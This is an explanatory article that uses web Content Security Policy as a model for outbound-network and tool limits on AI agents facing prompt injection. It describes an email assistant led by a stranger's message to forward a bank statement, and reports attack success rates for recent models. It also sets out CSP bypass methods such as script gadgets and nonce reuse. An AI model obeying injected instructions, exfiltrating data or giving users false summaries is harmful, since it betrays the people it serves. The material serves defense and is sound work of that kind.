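# Content Security Policy and outbound network limits as a second defense against injected text

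## Escaping, injected instructions and the case for a second limit

Content Security Policy (CSP) is a set of rules that a website sends to the browser with a page. The rules control which scripts may run on the page and where it may load images and other resources from. Its designers meant CSP as a second defense after escaping, which means rewriting special characters in untrusted text so that a program displays them instead of executing them. Programmers sometimes forget to escape text or escape it wrongly, and CSP limits the damage from these mistakes.

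Similarly, a large language model that reads an email or a web page may follow instructions that a stranger put there, and no equivalent of escaping exists for such text. Developers therefore use controls outside the model to restrict what its answers may load on the user's screen, which addresses it may fetch, which parts of the network it may reach and which tools it may use.

### A comment field

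Suppose a local newspaper's website lets readers comment on articles. The server stores whatever a reader types and inserts it into the page it sends to every later visitor. The visitor's browser receives the newspaper's text and the comment as a single string of characters, and those characters alone determine what it shows and what it runs. HTML, the language of web pages, reserves a few characters for this purpose. A left angle bracket opens a tag, and a script tag marks the start of a script. If a commenter types a script tag followed by some code, and the server copies the comment into the page unchanged, every visitor's browser runs that code.

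This flaw is cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker's script runs inside someone else's web page. The browser gives the commenter's script the same powers as the newspaper's own scripts, so the script can read a subscriber's account details off the page, submit forms in the subscriber's name and send what it reads to another server.

With escaping, the server would have replaced each left angle bracket in the comment with a short code that browsers display as a left angle bracket, then inserted the comment into the page. Browsers never treat that code as the start of a tag, so nothing in the comment would have run, and visitors would have seen some odd-looking text under the article. Escaping fully fixes the problem at that spot on the page and keeps the comment readable.

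Escaping is hard to apply everywhere, because a large site inserts untrusted text in many places and the characters that need rewriting differ between a paragraph, the address of a link and the inside of a script. An attacker needs only one place that the developers missed. Engineers therefore use defense in depth, which means adding a second limit on the assumption that the first defense will sometimes fail. On the newspaper's site, CSP is the second limit. If the comment reaches the page unescaped, the browser still checks the script against the site's rules before running it.

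### An email assistant

An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as search, email or a code runner, to carry out a task. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize the morning's email, and one message, from a stranger, asks the agent to find the user's latest bank statement and forward it to an address the stranger supplies. If the agent complies, the stranger has carried out a prompt injection, in which a language model follows text in a document, email or web page as if it were an instruction from its user. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", gives a similar case in which the stranger asks for password-reset emails.

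The sentence in that message contains no character to escape. It consists of letters, spaces and a full stop, as does a message from the user's sister asking for last summer's photographs. The sentence is an instruction because of its meaning, and a server that rewrote it to remove that meaning would destroy part of the mail the user wanted summarized.

In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which traces the difficulty to how the models work. In SQL injection, an older attack, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can stop it with parameterized queries, which pass the user's text to the database separately, so the database never interprets it as a command. XSS is a related attack, and its fixes also depend on the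 program handling data differently from instructions. A language model has no such distinction to enforce. It receives a sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next one.

Chat systems wrap each part of a conversation in role markers that show who it came from, and a server can strip forged markers out of incoming mail, which is escaping in the proper sense. This protection is limited because a stranger's sentence can steer the model without forged markers. Willison describes *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, in which Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models give more weight to the style of a passage than to the role tags around it. According to David C, marking off untrusted passages does make injection harder. But the model has only learned to follow the marking most of the time, whereas a browser's handling of an escaped bracket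 is fixed in code.

Filtering incoming mail has the same problem, since a filter can block known phrases, but an attacker can rephrase them. The more successful attacks also no longer look like commands. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026), by Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu, includes an email that outside researchers had reported in 2025. It reads like routine office correspondence about a restructuring, and in testing it worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's mail. To catch it, a filter would have to recognize that the email is deceptive, often without the context needed to tell.

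### Three conditions for data theft

Willison names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside. The email assistant in the example meets all three because it can open the bank statement, reads mail from anyone who has the address, and can send messages. Removing any one of these conditions would prevent this particular theft.

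The first two conditions are hard to give up, because an assistant is of little use if it cannot read private mail or can read mail only from people the user already trusts. That leaves the third condition to remove. Security engineers call sending private data to someone who should not have it exfiltration, and they call network traffic leaving a page, program or machine egress. With a limit on egress, the model may still accept the stranger's instruction and open the statement, but it cannot send the statement out.

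Willison lists seventeen cases between April 2023 and June 2025 in which researchers demonstrated this kind of theft against products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Slack, Anthropic and others. Almost all the vendors fixed the problem promptly, usually by closing the route by which data left, but the models still tended to follow injected instructions. The number of cases also suggests that there are many such routes. Any tool that makes a web request can carry data out, and so can an image that the user's screen loads or a link that the user clicks. An egress limit removes the third condition only if it covers every route.

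Even a perfect outbound network limit doesn't prevent every harm. An agent that follows an injected instruction can still delete files or give its user a false summary without sending anything to the attacker. Limits on the agent's tools address some of these harms.

When well built, these limits are deterministic, which means that ordinary code enforces them no matter what the model has been persuaded to do. If the mail server blocks messages to any address outside the user's contacts, it will block them however the stranger's message is worded. Training a model to resist injection makes it less likely to obey injected instructions, but doesn't guarantee that it won't.

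### How often current models still obey

Models still sometimes follow injected instructions, which is much of the reason for a second limit. They have improved a great deal during 2026, but the published rates at which they follow such instructions range from zero to well over half. Most of that spread comes from how the testers set up the attack.

The broadest test with human attackers was a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports 464 participants, 13 leading models and more than 272,000 attacks, or nearly 600 per person. To win, an attacker had to hijack the agent without the user noticing. Contestants could try repeatedly and adapt their approach, as a determined attacker would. Attackers succeeded against every model at least once. The paper by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) has co-authors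 from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes, so the finding is hard to attribute to a security vendor's sales interest.

Gray Swan has since turned attacks from its contests into a fixed benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives results on 1,810 of them, covering coding, computer use and other tool use. With safeguards switched on, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks come from contests held in the first months of the year, so their writers could not study Astra and adjust. An attacker who can do so would presumably succeed more often. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July, on a Gray Swan test,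 down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The two companies' figures may not rest on the same attacks and settings, so they are a poor basis for ranking the models.

OpenAI's internal tests gave a much more favorable result. OpenAI measured 99.79% robustness for Astra against indirect injections generated by GPT-Red, an automated attacker, or about one successful attack in 480 queries. The failure rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.77%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that such percentages count attempts in test environments and do not give the probability of a real breach. OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, so a high score partly measures how well that training worked. The 8.5% seems a better guide to what people can do, though it counts success within 15 attempts, while the internal figure counts single queries.

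Repetition matters because a stranger can easily send another email. The technology news site VentureBeat reported figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's February system card. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the cumulative success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, the cumulative rate would have passed 99% within 25 attempts. The lower observed rate suggests that nearly all attempts failed in some scenarios, while others needed only a few attempts. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

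The closest real-world match to the email assistant also used Opus 4.6. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email a test assistant and extract a secret it held, and Willison reports that about 6,000 attempts failed. Yet the same model had an injection rate of 78.6% on a computer screen. An injection rate describes a model in a particular setup facing particular attackers, and it does not carry over to the next product that uses the model.

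Safeguards around the model account for much of the recent gains. VentureBeat reports that injections against Opus 4.8 in a browser succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The Decoder reports no successful injections against Opus 5 in a browser across 129 scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test the company ran, but was also more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

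The most favorable result comes from Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned to attack its programming agent, Claude Code. The testers used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of their 720 attempts succeeded against three current models running in "auto mode", where a classifier decides which of the agent's actions may proceed. Willison found this encouraging but wanted more independent confirmation. By the usual statistical rule, zero successes in 720 independent trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. If each scenario should instead count as a single trial, the rate could be as high as about 4%.

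In late August 2026 Willison reported an attack on auto mode by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, which by Rehberger's count worked 80% of the time. The model ran ordinary code in a folder where the attacker had placed a hostile file. A reader pointed out to Willison that this was not strictly prompt injection, since the model never followed a stranger's instruction. That distinction is fair, and it strengthens the case for a second limit. Training a model to ignore injected instructions gives it no special protection against this attack, but a limit on outbound traffic can stop stolen data from leaving however the attacker got in. Rehberger advised running such agents in isolation and restricting their network access.

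### Containment or cure

David C argues that prompt injection may never be eliminated in the way that SQL injection can be, and describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with privileges that someone without them tricks into acting on their behalf. Engineers can normally fix such a program, but if the confusion is built into how it works, they can only reduce how often it happens and how much harm follows. David C advises concentrating on deterministic safeguards that constrain what the system can do. Where the remaining risk is intolerable, a language model may be the wrong tool. SQL injection is a warning because developers built databases into websites long before most sites had protected themselves, and about a decade of breaches followed.

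The laboratories are more hopeful, to different degrees. The Decoder notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that injection may never be fully solved. A few months later, Shadwell and Spânu wrote that they expect a "maximally intelligent" model to resist manipulation better than a human employee would, but added that using one will not always be feasible or affordable. Anthropic's staff go further. Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, said the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack", and Wu's colleague Thariq Shihipar suggested that the post announcing the Trajectory Labs result should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta", as Willison records.

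The case for containment would stand even if "never" proved too strong, and the 2026 figures give the optimists some support. OpenAI argues for limiting the impact of successful attacks by pointing out that a company that trusts its support staff still caps the refunds they can issue. An assistant that reads mail for millions of people will process far more hostile messages than any test has contained, so even a failure rate well below one percent would mean many thefts.

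David C's objection to the comparison with older injection attacks concerns the first defense, escaping, which has no counterpart for the stranger's email and probably cannot have one. CSP belongs to the second defense. It doesn't need to recognize hostile text, because the browser applies the site's rules to any script on the page. The argument about tokens doesn't rule out similar limits around an agent. Whether an agent can have a working equivalent of CSP depends on how the limits developers have built perform once a model starts following the stranger's instruction.

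## How a Content Security Policy decides which scripts run

CSP began at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. In *Reining in the Web with Content Security Policy*, Stamm, Sterne and Markham (2010) argued that a site's checks on what users type are important but never perfect. They proposed that each site tell the browser which sources it trusts, so the browser could refuse the rest. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) now maintains the standard, and its current draft, *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), warns developers not to use CSP in place of careful escaping.

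Mike West acknowledged in his primer *Content Security Policy* (2011) that perfect escaping would eliminate XSS, but even good tools did not achieve it. *Reshaping web defenses with strict Content Security Policy* (Janc, Spagnuolo and colleagues, 2016) states that Google had paid researchers more than $1.2 million in two years for reporting XSS flaws in its applications, even though developers had templates that escape text automatically and scanners that look for mistakes.

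Under the original design, a page with a CSP could not run inline scripts, meaning code written directly into the page, so developers had to move that code into separate files. The page also could not use functions such as eval, which run a string of text as code. Stamm and colleagues tried both bans on a private copy of Mozilla's Add-ons site. They counted 125 script tags with code inside them, 58 uses of eval and 182 event handlers, which are snippets of code that run when the user clicks part of the page or does something similar. They had never worked on the site, and rewriting most of this code took them about four hours. They then planted an inline script to imitate an attack, and Firefox blocked it. The test was modest, since it covered one medium-sized site and an attack that CSP's own designers had chosen.

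Ian Hickson, who edited the HTML standard at the time, doubted that ordinary developers would manage as well. In *Comments on the Content Security Policy specification* (2009), he called the proposal "orders of magnitude too complicated" to succeed. He expected developers to rely on whatever seemed to solve their problem, and thought that more complexity would lead them to make more mistakes, mostly omissions. Surveys of deployed policies later confirmed much of this.

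Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, shipped experimental versions of Content Security Policy in 2011. Roth, Backes and Stock (2020) recount in *Assessing the Impact of Script Gadgets on CSP at Scale* that the 2012 version of the standard let sites identify trusted scripts only by host name or address, and that Level 2 added hashes and nonces. Level 2 is still the finished standard, although W3C expects Level 3 to replace it.

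### From header to verdict

When a subscriber opens an article, the newspaper's server sends the page together with headers, short lines of information that the browser reads before the page. The Content-Security-Policy header contains the policy. A developer can also write the policy into the page, but the browser then applies it only to what comes after it.

The browser splits the policy into directives at each semicolon. Each directive has a name, such as script-src, usually followed by a list of permitted sources. If a name appears twice, the browser uses the first directive and ignores the second, so a developer can't permit another host by adding a second script-src directive.

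As the page loads, the browser checks each item against the directive for its type. It checks a file before the request leaves the user's machine, so a forbidden server never receives it. If a permitted server redirects the request, the browser checks the new address too. It checks again when the response arrives. An inline script involves no request, so the browser checks it just before running it. A separate check covers eval and similar functions.

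If an item fails, the browser blocks it and loads the rest of the page. It can also send a violation report to an address the site has chosen. The report identifies the page, the directive and the blocked item, and a site can ask for the first 40 characters of a blocked inline script. Stamm and colleagues saw these reports as an early warning, because even if few visitors had a browser that supported CSP, the site could learn from their reports about a flaw that endangered everyone. The reports contain text that an attacker may have written, so W3C advises developers to escape it before displaying it on a dashboard.

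If a site sends its rules in the Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only header instead, the browser reports violations without blocking anything. Developers use this mode to learn what a new policy would break, then fix those parts of the site and start enforcing the policy. Until the policy is enforced, an injected script runs as it would without one.

A site can also send several policies at once, which lets it enforce its current rules while it tests stricter ones in report-only mode. An item must satisfy every enforced policy, so adding another can only tighten the restrictions.

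### What the main directives cover

CSP has more than a dozen directives, and six of them matter most here.

| Directive | What it governs | If the policy omits it |
|---|---|---|
| script-src | Script files, inline scripts, and functions that run text as code | default-src applies |
| object-src | Plugins, such as the old Flash player | default-src applies |
| img-src | Images | default-src applies |
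| connect-src | Requests that scripts make in the background to send or fetch data | default-src applies |
| default-src | Every type of loaded resource that has no directive of its own | The browser allows those resources from anywhere |
| base-uri | The base tag, which sets the starting point for shortened addresses on the page | No limit; default-src does not apply |

The browser never merges default-src with a more specific directive, so if a policy has both default-src and script-src, the browser uses only script-src for scripts. W3C suggests starting with a default-src that permits nothing and adding only the resource types the page needs.

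The base-uri directive protects against injected base tags. Sites often give only a script's file name and let the browser fill in the rest of the address. An injected base tag changes what the browser fills in, so a script tag the newspaper wrote could load a file from the attacker's server.

The object-src directive dates from a time when plugins could run script in the page that contained them. Browsers no longer run Flash, and W3C's recommended "strict" policy leaves object-src out. Weichselbaum's *Mitigate cross-site scripting (XSS) with a strict Content Security Policy (CSP)*, a Google guide for developers, still includes it.

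Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016), in *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, argue that nearly all of CSP's benefit comes from two of these directives, script-src and object-src, because an attacker who can run a script can get around the others. Suppose the newspaper limits images and background requests to its own server, but a script in a comment still runs. That script can change a subscriber's email address by sending a request to the newspaper's server, which connect-src has to permit for the site to work. It can also rewrite the article or put a false login form over it without loading anything from elsewhere. The remaining directives help against attacks that use no script, but only on a page where the policy already keeps hostile scripts from running. Once a hostile script has run, they don't reliably prevent data theft.

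### Ways of marking a trusted script

CSP's original method is the host allowlist. The newspaper might send this policy:

```
Content-Security-Policy: default-src 'self'; script-src 'self' scripts.example; object-src 'none'; base-uri 'none'
```

The keyword 'self' means the page's own origin, and scripts.example stands for an outside company whose code the newspaper uses, perhaps to draw maps. The browser loads script files only from those two places, and it refuses all inline scripts because the policy doesn't permit them.

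Allowing scripts by host is safe only if everything on each listed host is safe to run. Weichselbaum and colleagues describe several ways this condition fails. Some servers build a script on request and copy part of the requested address into it, which gives whoever wrote the address some control over the code. Some hosts offer libraries that interpret ordinary markup as instructions. Others store files from users, and a browser may accept one of these files as valid script. None of these behaviors is a security flaw on the host itself, so the host's owner has no reason to change them.

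A developer can narrow an entry to a single file or folder, but after a redirect the browser ignores the path and checks only the host. W3C accepted this loss of precision because hostile pages could otherwise use CSP to discover where other sites redirect their visitors.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a script's exact text with a standard formula. The developer lists the hash in the policy, and the browser runs an inline script only if it computes the same hash from the script's text. Changing even one character changes the hash, so an attacker cannot alter an approved script and still have it run, but the developer has to update the policy after every edit. Weichselbaum recommends hashes for pages that a server stores and sends to everyone unchanged. CSP Level 3 also allows hashes for script files if the script tag states the file's expected hash.

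A hash restricts what a script contains but not when it runs. In W3C's example, a site approves the hash of an event handler that transfers money when the user clicks a button. An attacker could inject the same code as an ordinary script, which would run without a click.

A nonce marks the script's tag instead. Each time the server sends the page, it generates a new random value, puts that value in the policy and adds it to every script tag that the site itself wrote. The browser runs a script only if the two values match. In the policy below, the server replaces the word in braces with the new value:

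```
Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'nonce-{RANDOM}' 'strict-dynamic'; object-src 'none'; base-uri 'none'
```

The W3C recommends that a nonce contain at least 128 random bits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. An attacker has almost no chance of guessing it if the server chooses a new one for every response. If the server reuses a nonce, an attacker can visit the site, read the nonce from the page and put it in an injected tag. The browser runs a script with the right nonce even if the script's host isn't on the allowlist in the same directive.

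Before CSP, a 2007 system called BEEP approved scripts by their hashes, and another called Noncespaces labeled a page's legitimate markup with random values. Stamm and colleagues discussed both systems in 2010 but chose to approve content by its host, partly because they wanted to control images, plugins and other content as well as scripts. For scripts at least, the CSP standard has since moved back toward using hashes and random values.

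Trusted scripts often add further scripts while they run, and a plain nonce policy can block these. A map library, for example, may fetch its components one at a time without the page's nonce, so the browser would block them and the map would fail. With the keyword 'strict-dynamic', the browser also runs scripts that a trusted script creates through the browser's own functions, and it ignores any list of hosts. It still blocks a script tag without a nonce that trusted code writes into the page as text. Weichselbaum and colleagues, who proposed the keyword, reasoned that this adds little risk, because an attacker must already be running a script to create another one.

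The paper's main case study was Google Maps Activities, an application with 4 million monthly users. It adopted an enforced allowlist policy in February 2015. By the end of the year, its developers had made five major changes to keep the application working, and the list had grown to 15 long paths. At least one of those paths still led to a server response that an attacker could turn into script. The developers had already added nonces to the page's scripts, so moving to nonces with 'strict-dynamic' required no rewriting. They had not needed to change the policy again by the time of the paper. Google employees wrote the paper and were promoting their own proposal, but the maintenance burden they describe would affect any large site that depends on other companies' code.

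W3C includes 'strict-dynamic' in its recommended policy but advises developers to avoid the keyword where they can, because it extends trust to scripts that nobody has listed. A site that wants tighter control can enforce a nonce policy and a separate host allowlist together, so that a script needs both the right nonce and an approved source.

### The comment field under three policies

Suppose the newspaper's server fails to escape a comment that contains a script tag with code inside it.

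**Inline scripts allowed.** The newspaper's developers have added the keyword 'unsafe-inline' to script-src because CSP was blocking their own inline scripts. The browser therefore runs the inline script in the comment too. The policy may also list approved hosts, but the list doesn't block the commenter's code, which is already in the page. The subscriber has no more protection from this script than on a site with no policy. W3C tells browsers to ignore 'unsafe-inline' when the same directive contains a nonce or a hash, so a site can keep the keyword for very old browsers without weakening the policy in current ones.

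**Host allowlist.** Under the allowlist policy above, the browser refuses to run the comment's inline script. The commenter might then try a script tag that points to a file on their own server, but that host isn't on the list, so the browser never sends the request. If the tag points to a file on scripts.example, which is on the list, the browser fetches the file and runs it. The attack fails if all the outside company's files on that host are harmless when a stranger chooses which one to load, but if one of them lets the commenter supply code, that code runs with the same access as the newspaper's own scripts.

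Under the nonce policy, the browser blocks the comment's script because its tag has no nonce. It does so even if the tag points to scripts.example, because the host no longer matters. The commenter cannot copy a valid nonce from an earlier visit, since the server picks a new one each time it sends the page. The newspaper's own scripts carry the new nonce, so they run.

The nonce protects the visitor only if the server adds it to the newspaper's own script tags and no others. If the server assembled the whole page, comments included, and then added the nonce to every script tag, the browser would run the attacker's script too. Stamm and colleagues raised this objection to Noncespaces in 2010, and it applies equally to a carelessly built nonce policy.

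The rest of the comment still appears on the page. The policy shown above controls only scripts, plugins and the base tag, so any image or form in the comment loads as usual.

### What a nonce policy still misses

A valid nonce marks a script tag as written by the site, but some of the text inside the tag may have come from elsewhere. If the newspaper's server copies a commenter's display name into one of its own inline scripts without escaping it, part of the name can run as code, because the nonce applies to the whole script. Weichselbaum lists this as a case that a strict policy does not cover, so the server still has to escape the name.

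An attacker who can control a script's address can cause similar trouble. Suppose a trusted script uses a setting from the page to choose which file to load, and an attacker can change that setting. Under 'strict-dynamic', the browser loads the file from any host because a trusted script requested it. The older method, a host allowlist, is stronger in this case because it would at least limit the attacker to the listed hosts.

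An attacker may also try to take over a nonce already on the page. An unfinished tag in a comment can make the browser misread the trusted script tag that follows and attach its nonce to the attacker's script. The W3C requires browsers to check for signs of this and ignore the nonce if they find any. Style sheets could also leak the nonce because they can react to values written in a tag, so browsers now hide the nonce from them.

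The hardest failures to find involve trusted code that turns an attacker's text into script. Roth and colleagues call such code a script gadget, a term from earlier work by Lekies and colleagues. Suppose the newspaper has a script that copies the text of a label attached to each comment into a highlighted box and treats that text as HTML. When the comment arrives, the label is only data, so CSP has no script to block. The newspaper's own script then turns the label into live markup.

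Whether the attack succeeds depends on how the trusted code inserts the text. If the code only adds the text to the page as markup, the browser blocks any event handler in it, because the policy has not approved the handler. Some widely used library functions also look for script tags in the text and recreate each one through the browser's own functions so that the scripts will run. Under 'strict-dynamic', the browser treats each recreated script as one that trusted code created, and runs it. The keyword was designed on the assumption that an attacker cannot create a script without already running one, but a gadget such as this creates the script for the attacker.

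### Trusted Types

A script gadget is one route to DOM-based XSS, in which the site's own scripts turn hostile text into code after the page has reached the browser. (The DOM, or Document Object Model, is the browser's working copy of the page, which scripts can read and change.) Escaping on the server may never process this text, because some of it comes from places such as the page's address. According to W3C's *Trusted Types* (2024), more than 60 browser features can run text as code or treat it as markup. Security engineers call these features injection sinks. Reviewers often miss dangerous uses of them because a program may select which feature to use only while it is running.

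Trusted Types makes the browser refuse plain text at these sinks. The developer writes a function that makes text safe, usually by removing anything that could run. The browser wraps the function's output in a special object, and the sinks accept only such objects. MDN's reference page *Trusted Types API* describes two CSP directives that enforce this system. The require-trusted-types-for directive turns on the check at the sinks, and trusted-types lists the cleaning functions that the site's code may register, which prevents a library from adding a lax one of its own.

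On the newspaper's site, the script that copies labels would stop with an error the first time it tried to insert one as plain text. The developer would then have to send the label through the cleaning function, which would remove any script before the label reached the box. Reviewers can concentrate on a few short functions instead of searching the whole program for every place where text might reach a sink.

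Adoption has been slow. According to URIports' *Beyond script-src*, Google's proposal dates from 2019 and Chrome and Edge have supported it since May 2020, but Safari added support only in September 2025 and Firefox in February 2026. Changing an existing site also takes work, which Google described as still largely manual in an early report on adoption. Developers can ease the migration with a default cleaning function, which the browser applies to any plain text that old code sends to a sink. MDN recommends this only as a temporary measure while developers rewrite that code.

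Trusted Types guarantees that text has passed through a cleaning function, but the browser doesn't check that the function works. It accepts the result even if the function returns its input unchanged. Trusted Types also can't stop some gadgets, because certain template libraries interpret expressions in the page themselves and call functions directly, so the attacker's text doesn't have to reach a sink. Nor does it check a script tag that the server has already written into the page, as in the original unescaped comment. The nonce blocks that script, so a site needs both Trusted Types and nonces to protect against both kinds of XSS.

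## How often deployed policies would have stopped an attack

The newspaper's policy matters only if a flaw lets a comment reach the page unescaped. Researchers have mostly tested policies by collecting them from live sites and checking whether an attacker who had already found such a flaw could get past them. These checks don't show whether a policy ever prevented an attack, because a site with a weak policy may have no flaw to exploit, and attackers may never try a site with a strong one. Evidence of prevented attacks is scarce, and most of it comes from Google.

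### The 2016 survey

Weichselbaum and colleagues conducted what was then the largest study of CSP, using Google's search index of about 106 billion pages on a billion host names. Only 0.16% of the host names sent a CSP. About a million of those belonged to five e-commerce applications that reused a few policies, so the researchers counted each distinct policy once. That left 26,011 policies, of which 22,425 were in enforcing mode and meant to restrict scripts.

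A program checked each policy for four weaknesses. A policy failed if it allowed inline scripts without using a nonce, had no rule for plugins, accepted scripts from any host, or listed a host that served something an attacker could turn into a script. To find such hosts, the researchers searched the index for servers that include text from the request in the script they return, and found them on 194,908 domains. They also found copies of AngularJS, a library that interprets expressions in a page's markup, on 101,330 domains.

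| Weakness | All policies meant to restrict scripts (22,425) | Strict policies (2,437) |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed inline scripts | 87.63% | 0% |
| Had no rule for plugins | 9.4% | 14.28% |
| Accepted scripts from any host | 21.48% | 0% |
| Listed an unsafe host | 79.17% | 41.65% |
| Had at least one weakness | 94.68% | 51.05% |

So 94.68% of the policies meant to restrict scripts were ineffective, mostly because they allowed inline scripts. The researchers thought some of these sites might still be rewriting their code and would tighten their policies later, so they looked separately at 2,437 strict policies, which neither allowed inline scripts nor accepted every host. The developers using these strict policies had done the hard work of moving code out of the page, but the program could still bypass 51.05% of the policies.

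A missing plugin rule matters little now that Flash is gone. Even without that weakness, at least 41.65% of the strict policies would have failed because they listed an unsafe host. The true share was probably higher, because the program checked the listed hosts for only two of the many kinds of unsafe content.

### Why longer allowlists were weaker

The median policy listed 12 hosts, and the longest had 512 entries. The program could bypass 94.8% of policies with 12 hosts, but very short lists were still fairly safe.

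A single unsafe host defeats the whole list, so each added host makes failure more likely. If every host independently had a 22% chance of being unsafe, a list of 12 would fail about 95% of the time. Real lists are less varied than that, because many sites trust the same popular services. Of the 15 most common hosts, 12 allowed a full bypass and two more did so if the policy also permitted eval. Fixing the ten hosts that caused the most trouble would have changed little. Those ten were enough to bypass 68% of all policies, but the remaining hosts were enough to bypass 66%.

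Most of these hosts were running legitimate services. Suppose scripts.example, the outside company on the newspaper's allowlist, supplies weather forecasts as a script and lets each customer name the function that receives the data. The newspaper's developer names a function that draws a chart. A commenter who can add a script tag to the page can request the same forecast and name a different function.

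On a site without CSP, the commenter would not need this feature because they could load a script from their own server. CSP blocks that easier route, which makes the forecast service worth abusing. The company behind the service may not know that the newspaper has a policy. The allowlist relied on the false assumption that files on a trusted host are safe no matter who chooses which one to load. The same assumption later proved false in allowlists for AI products.

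### Ten thousand sites over seven years

*Complex Security Policy?* (Roth, Barron and colleagues, 2020) tracked 10,000 popular sites from 2012 to 2018 using headers saved in the Internet Archive. By the last month, 1,032 of the sites enforced a CSP, but only 421 used it to restrict scripts. The others used it for simpler jobs, such as switching insecure requests to encrypted connections or controlling which sites could display their pages in a frame. About 90% of the script policies had an obvious weakness, usually permission for inline scripts. The 2016 survey found a similar figure in a different sample.

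The researchers also found that an allowlist can become unsafe when nobody has edited it. A policy identifies a company by its domain name, and domain names expire and change hands. Of 373 sites that listed at least one domain for scripts, 50 had at some point trusted a domain that an attacker might have been able to use:

- Fifteen sites listed domains that had expired or that nobody had registered, so anyone could have bought them. On the restaurant site Zomato, the opening lasted 39 days.
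- Eleven sites listed what appears to be a misspelled domain. The credit agency Experian did so for seven months.
- Twenty-six sites listed domains that pointed to private network addresses. An attacker on the same local network as a visitor could have answered at such an address and supplied a script. Dropbox, whose policy was otherwise very good, had this problem for three months.

These developers had assumed that a domain on the list would always lead to the company they had in mind. To avoid relying on that assumption, a site has to check every domain when adding it and keep checking afterward, which is a lot of work for a list with hundreds of entries.

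Building a working allowlist can take years. Airbnb began testing a policy in report-only mode in November 2014 with 17 approved sites for scripts. By the following March the list had grown to 21, and Airbnb then allowed scripts from any host with an encrypted connection. It began enforcing the policy in May 2015, switched it off about a week later and restored it that month. Over the next two and a half years it changed the policy 222 times, mainly to update the hashes of its inline scripts, while still accepting scripts from any such host. In January 2018 Airbnb enforced a limited list but reversed the change after three days. It successfully enforced a limited list in March 2018, more than three years after it began testing. Stamm and colleagues had converted their test site in about four hours, but they didn't have to keep it running for customers while its code and suppliers changed.

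Of the 449 sites that tested a policy for scripts or other content in report-only mode, only 130 went on to enforce one. Another 86 enforced a CSP only for encryption or framing. Roth, Barron and colleagues tried to find out why 63 sites had dropped content restrictions after enforcing them for at least a month. On 15 of them, they found material that the policy would have blocked. Code from outside companies was responsible on nine of these sites and the site's own code on eight, including two where both were responsible.

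Only 40 sites had a reasonably strict policy at the end of the study. Sixteen were adult sites with identical allowlists. Their operators removed event handlers from one site, where they served only to track visitors, and then did the same on the others. GitHub moved its scripts onto its own servers, which cut its list from five sites to one address. In both cases the developers had few outside scripts to accommodate or little code to rewrite. Of 467 sites that never removed their unsafe settings, 68% had event handlers on the front page, and a nonce cannot approve an event handler.

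### Why developers loosen their policies

Header surveys can show that a site allows inline scripts but not why its developers chose to. For *12 Angry Developers* (2021), Roth, Gröber and colleagues interviewed 12 developers who had worked with CSP and watched them write a policy for a small note-taking application. The application contained inline scripts, event handlers and code from other companies, because earlier research had identified these as obstacles.

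Ten of the 12 developers blamed time, money or a lack of knowledge for missing or weak policies. Half said that companies treat security as a secondary goal during development. A team usually builds the application first and adds a CSP later, when the code already contains many things that CSP forbids. The team can then rewrite the code or, with very little work, add a single keyword that allows inline scripts. Developers also feared an outage. One warned that "it's very easy to break your site with CSP", for instance by forgetting a payment service that only one page uses.

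Some obstacles were outside the developers' control. Six said their choice of web framework could prevent a successful deployment because it or its plugins might not work with CSP. Eight complained that browsers supported different features. Four said outside services and libraries had forced them to loosen a policy even when their own code complied.

In the programming task, 10 of the 12 participants approved an outside company's entire domain, a practice the 2016 survey had found unsafe. One approved a file's full address. None used a nonce for outside code, though that would have been the simplest secure solution. The interviewers traced this partly to popular guides, which presented nonces as a way to allow inline scripts and used whole domains in their main examples. Tools that generate a policy automatically also listed domains, and they either allowed all inline code or blocked it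 and broke the page.

Twelve interviewees are too few to show how common each problem is, and most of them worked in Germany. All of them had experience with CSP, so developers new to it would probably find it harder. The interview findings are consistent with a survey that Roth, Barron and colleagues sent to site operators. Of 31 operators who knew about CSP, 29 thought it could help protect their site against XSS, but 23 said their site would break under a reasonably secure policy.

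### Policies in 2025 and 2026

CSP is now much more common. The HTTP Archive crawls millions of websites and publishes a yearly review called the Web Almanac. The 2025 edition's *Security* chapter puts CSP adoption at 21.9% of sites, up from 18.5% a year earlier. As in 2018, most sites with a policy use it for encryption and framing. Among policies with a script-src directive, 92% contain the keyword that allows inline scripts, 77% permit eval, about 20% use nonces and about 10% use 'strict-dynamic'.

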